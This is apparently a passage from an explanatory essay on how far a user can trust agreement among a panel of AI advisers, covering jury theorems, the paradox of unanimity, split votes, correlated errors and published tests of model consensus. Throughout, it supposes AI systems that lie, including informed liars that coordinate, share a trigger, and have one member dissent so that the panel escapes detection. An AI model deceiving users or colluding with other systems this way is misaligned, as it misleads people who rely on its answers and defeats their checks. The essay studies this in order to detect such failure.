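Suppose every system has a signal accuracy of 0.7, and liars decide independently when to reverse their beliefs. The user knows nothing about f or λ and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each. On average, a quarter of reports are then lies, so a single report is right with probability 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6.

A very large panel is right if its average report accuracy is above one half, and wrong if it is below. If the lies are independent, the average is above one half when fλ is below one half. The probability that two numbers chosen at random between 0 and 1 have a product below one half is ½ + ½ ln 2, or about 0.85. The user's confidence in the majority therefore rises towards a limit of about 85% as the panel grows.

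The last column of the table covers informed liars who all lie on the same questions. If they make up more than about 29% of a large panel, the panel gets those questions wrong.

| Systems on the panel | Confidence in the majority, independent lies | Confidence in the majority, coordinated informed lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 73% | 64% |
| 101 | 83% | 64% |
| Very many | 85% | 64% |

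The limit in each column is the probability that average report accuracy on the question exceeds one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann's revised jury theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the same limit for voters whose accuracy varies with the circumstances of each question. Here the accuracy may be fixed but unknown to the user. The mathematics is the same because in both cases all the votes depend on one unknown quantity, which adding voters doesn't change. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the classical conclusion that very large groups are infallible "more than dubious".

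The user can learn something about the liars from how the votes split. If a very large panel splits 62% to 38%, its average accuracy must be either 62% or 38%. With independent lies and the assumptions above, 62% is about seven times as likely, so the user can be 88% confident in the majority. If the split is 55% to 45%, confidence falls to 68%. Adding systems would make the measured split more precise, but would not show which side is right.

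The revised theorem assumes that average accuracy is at least as likely to be a given distance above one half as the same distance below it. If so, the majority is always at least as likely to be right as the minority. The assumption is reasonable for most questions people ask an AI system, but less safe for questions on which many systems might have the same reason to lie.

### When everyone agrees

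Unanimity seems to be the strongest evidence a panel can give, but a small chance of a shared failure changes this. Suppose that advisers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, except that on 1% of questions they all give the same false answer. The cause could be a common misconception or a shared trigger for lying. If the question has two answers, equally likely beforehand, the probability that a unanimous answer from n advisers is correct is

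0.99 × 0.8ⁿ / [0.99 × (0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ) + 0.01].

| Advisers | How often they all agree | Confidence in their unanimous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | 0.79 |
| 4 | 42% of questions | 0.97 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.53 |
| 30 | 1% | 0.11 |

Confidence rises at first because independent advisers seldom all make the same mistake, then falls because they also seldom all get the answer right. Twenty independent advisers are all right on only about 1% of questions, and the shared failure is roughly as rare, so when all twenty agree, the shared failure is about as likely an explanation as all of them being right independently.

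The minister loses 1 unit by evacuating the valley and 10 by staying if the dam fails, so the minister should stay only if the chance of failure is below 10%. If ten such advisers all say that the dam will hold, that chance is 8.6%, and the minister should stay. If an eleventh agrees, the chance rises to 10.5%, and the minister should evacuate.

A larger panel is still more reliable overall. The majority of twenty advisers is right on almost 99% of questions, because only unanimous answers are suspect and the advisers are hardly ever unanimous. Under these assumptions, a single dissenter rules out the shared failure, so a vote of 19 to 1 would make the minister almost certain of the majority's answer. But a real misconception might mislead only nineteen of the twenty systems, and liars who coordinate could have one of them dissent.

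Researchers call this effect the paradox of unanimity. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated it for police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a line of people. On the figures they use, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased parade, for example one where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of parades are biased and the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, their formula gives a probability of guilt that peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to 52% with thirteen. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

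In the parade, confidence falls towards 50%, because a biased parade provides no evidence about guilt. In the adviser example it falls towards zero, because the shared answer is always false. Gunn and colleagues also describe a milder failure, in which the evidence becomes less accurate but still has some connection with the truth. Confidence then dips and recovers as more evidence arrives. Shared lying by informed systems is the worst kind of failure, and the user of an AI panel would need to know which kind to expect.

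Under ancient Jewish law, a defendant went free if every judge of the Sanhedrin, a court with 23 members for ordinary capital cases, found him guilty. Gunn and colleagues argue that this rule is statistically sound, because unanimity suggests a fault in the proceedings.

### Why honest panels split

If complete agreement can be suspicious, disagreement can be innocent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel appears divided when all its members are candid, independent and equally accurate. They count a panel as split if at least two members support each answer, so a lone dissenter is not enough. For K advisers with accuracy p, and q = 1 − p, the probability of a split is

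1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both approach zero as the panel grows, so a large panel almost always splits unless its members are always right. Twenty advisers with p = 0.9 have a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet they split on about 61% of questions.

As more advisers join a panel, a correct majority and a split vote both become almost certain, but at different speeds. Let p be each adviser's accuracy and q = 1 − p. In a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about √(4pq) and the chance of near-unanimity by about p. For p = 0.7 these factors are 0.92 and 0.7, so near-unanimity becomes rare faster than a wrong majority does. For p = 0.9 they are 0.6 and 0.9, so the order is reversed. The factors are equal when p = 4q, or p =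 0.8.

If p is at least 4/5, a correct majority is more likely than a split in a panel of any size. For lower values of p, a split becomes more likely once the panel is large enough. This first happens with 6 advisers if p = 0.6, 14 if p = 0.7 and 32 if p = 0.75.

A user can't tell from the boundary when to distrust a panel, because a split and a correct majority usually occur together. With 14 advisers and p = 0.7, both happen on 89% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues offer the boundary as a reference point for designers deciding how to display several answers, and they have not yet tested whether people's reactions change around it.

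The size of the majority is more useful. When p is known and the advisers are independent, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are (p/q) raised to the power of its lead. Fourteen advisers with p = 0.7 have a correct majority 94% of the time, but if they split 8 to 6, the majority has only an 84.5% chance of being right. Two advisers who agree have the same chance, since their lead is also two votes. If eight of the fourteen say that the dam will hold, the minister should still evacuate, because a 15.5% chance of failure is too high. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that a system that combines several answers into one still show a minority's warning of serious danger.

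### What a split reveals about lying

Honest panels split so often that a split is very weak evidence of lying. Eleven honest advisers with p = 0.7 split on 89% of questions. If four of them each lie half the time, independently, the panel splits on 96%. A user who thought the two panels equally likely, and then saw a split, should raise the probability that the panel has liars only from 50% to 52%.

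Coordinated liars can make splits less common. If the four liars know the answers and all lie on the same half of questions, the panel splits on nearly all of those questions but on only 67% of the rest, where the four all answer correctly. Overall it splits on 83% of questions, less often than the candid panel. A panel consisting only of copies that share a trigger might never split when they lie. A split also doesn't show which side the liars are on, because it would be equally likely if the right and wrong answers were swapped.

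How often advisers split over many questions can show that they are not independent. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers with p = 0.7, in which a shared factor accounted for part of each adviser's chance of error.

| Share of variation due to the shared factor | Questions on which the panel splits | Questions on which all 14 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | One in 20 million |
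| 20% | 82.5% | One in 2,000 |
| 50% | 63% | One in 66 |

A user who knows the advisers' accuracy could therefore compare the observed rate of splits with the rate expected from independent advisers, and treat a shortfall as a warning. But easy questions also produce agreement, and so can unequal accuracy among the advisers. Some kinds of dependence make splits more common. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, positively correlated votes among four advisers raise the rate of splits from 26% to 40%. A shortfall that remains after allowing for difficulty and unequal accuracy suggests a common influence, which could as easily be shared training data as a shared reason to lie.

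### Tests of consensus among AI models

Tests on real models, with no planted deceivers, seem to disagree about the value of consensus. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied questions with no convenient way to check an answer. Across five benchmarks, polling was not consistently more accurate than a single answer, even at 25 times the cost. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be a later version of the same work, covers question answering and forecasting and reports that models often agree because they make the same mistakes.

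*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help and that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources.

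That conclusion is too strong for a user who doesn't know which model is best. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote was more accurate than 11 of them. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. A unanimous answer was therefore right at least 95% of the time, even if the models all chose the same wrong option on each of those 5.

The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and presents this as a sign that the group collectively knows the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 98.7% of the time, so the figure is little evidence of knowledge.

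The models were clearly not independent. Fifteen independent models with these accuracies would have had a correct majority on at least 98% of questions, and would have been unanimously correct on about 3 questions instead of the actual 95. Part of the difference arises because some questions were easy for every model. Others were hard for every model, several because they depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one because it concerned a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. The models had no internet access, so asking more models would not have supplied the missing document.

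*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports a more favourable result. One model wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Four models, including that one, then formed a panel and each solved the problem separately. The panel's most common answer determined which solution to select. The next table compares this method with selecting the first model's most common answer. The last column shows how often the panel was right when it was unanimous.

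| Questions | Most common answer from one model | Selected by the panel of four | Unanimous panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (30 problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 100% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics (500) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (198) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge with up to ten options (1,000) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 70.2% |

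On AIME 2024 the panel scored 56.7%, the most any selection could have scored, because the other problems had no right answer among the 12 solutions. This was a gain of six problems out of 30. On GPQA the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The scores there were also not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the result comes from models that did poorly on the questions, and a stronger panel might agree for better reasons.

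These studies differ partly in what they compare consensus with. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compare it with a single answer, Manrique and colleagues with the best of 15 models, and Liu mainly with repeated answers from one model. Liu also accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, as they were on Colombian law. The remaining differences concern the type of question, how correlated the errors are, and whether checks are available.

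Agreement between AI systems is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time and err independently. On a problem with 100 equally likely wrong answers, they agree on the right answer 16% of the time and on a wrong one less than 0.4% of the time, so an agreed answer is right about 98% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, they agree on the wrong answer 36% of the time, so an agreed answer is right only 31% of the time. If half of each model's errors on the first problem go to the same wrong answer, an agreed answer is right about 64% of the time. Competition mathematics resembles the first case. On GPQA, Liu found that unanimous errors came from shared habits, such as reporting a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use when the question required another.

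In Liu's tests, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. Using different families therefore lowered the correlation but left much of it in place. When Liu compared panels with the same size and average accuracy on AIME 2024, panels of different models beat panels of one repeated model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points.

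In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) derived how much error remains no matter how many systems are combined. They assume that part of each system's tendency to err comes from a difficulty that all the systems share. If each system is wrong 20% of the time and the shared part accounts for half of the variation, even the best way to combine unlimited answers is wrong on 12% of questions. If the shared part accounts for a fifth, the limit is 3%. This remaining error is the share of questions on which the systems' average accuracy is below one half, which also limits the user who doesn't know f and λ.

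If a user can test each answer, one right answer among many is enough. A programmer can run ten candidate programs and keep one that works, even if the other nine fail in the same way. Without a test, a user who relies on agreement will pick the right answer only if it is the most common one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues contrast mathematics and code, where outside checks can reject wrong answers, with questions of fact that lack such checks. Liu's results show that agreement can also help on mathematics without a check, presumably because models can work out the answer from the problem itself. Models can't do this for the contents of a legal document they have never seen.

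These tests gave the models no reason to lie, so a panel that agrees reliably on mathematics could still agree on a lie about a subject where its members share a motive or trigger for lying.

### Different sources of evidence

A user who can't make a panel more honest can still make its agreement more informative, most effectively by giving its members different evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) point out that the classical theorem is unrealistic in concluding that very large juries are almost certain to be right. They replace its assumption of independence with a model in which jurors share their evidence, so a jury of any size is limited by what that evidence supports. If an inspection report on the dam is misleading, a thousand systems that read it carefully will all be misled.

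A second source can make unanimous agreement much stronger evidence. Suppose the twenty advisers in the example form two panels of ten, each with its own source and its own 1% chance of a shared failure. If the failures are independent, a unanimous answer from all twenty is right with probability 0.99, compared with 0.53 when one failure could affect everyone. For all twenty to agree on a falsehood through shared failures, both panels would have to fail at once, which happens on only one question in 10,000.

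The benefit depends on the failures being independent. Two inspection reports may rely on the same faulty instrument, and two AI systems may have learned from the same web pages even if different companies made them. Measured errors are correlated across companies, so knowing who developed two systems is a poor guide to whether they fail independently. Turkmen and colleagues select models by how much each one adds to those already chosen. They report better results than from taking the most accurate models, but their method needs data on how the models err. Using different evidence also doesn't help with systems that would lie whatever they had read.

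### Answers before discussion

The user should also collect each system's answer before the systems see one another's. Suppose that five advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. If they answer separately, they all agree on about a third of questions, and are then right 99.9% of the time. If the other four instead adopt the first one's answer, they agree on every question and are right on 80%. A user who sees only a unanimous answer can't tell whether it represents five judgements or one. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that had answered correctly alone gave wrong answers after seeing a simulated consensus against them.

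Even when AI systems answer separately, their answers may not be independent, because the systems may share misleading evidence or a trigger for lying. Answers given before the systems share information are also of little use when each system holds only part of the evidence. In Yan and colleagues' stories about moved objects, for example, the agents had to exchange what they knew.

### Independent checks of agreed answers

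Of these precautions, only checking answers against something other than another AI system can reveal a failure shared by the whole panel, and only if the checks include questions on which the panel agreed. Liu describes a procedure that saves effort by asking two models first and consulting the full panel only if they disagree. On MATH-500, it matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. But a user who applied the same rule to checks, and investigated only disagreements, would never examine a lie that every system told.

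In the example with a 1% shared failure, almost half of the unanimous answers from twenty advisers are false, so a user who checks five of those answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is false. The same chance requires 34 checks with ten advisers and more than 100 with four, because a smaller share of their unanimous answers is false. But the twenty advisers agree on only about 2% of questions, so the user would have to ask over 200 questions to collect five unanimous answers.

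As with a single adviser, the panel's clean record on other questions doesn't rule out a shared lie about one dam. Before deciding to stay in the valley, the minister would still need an engineer to inspect the dam without relying on the panel's answer.
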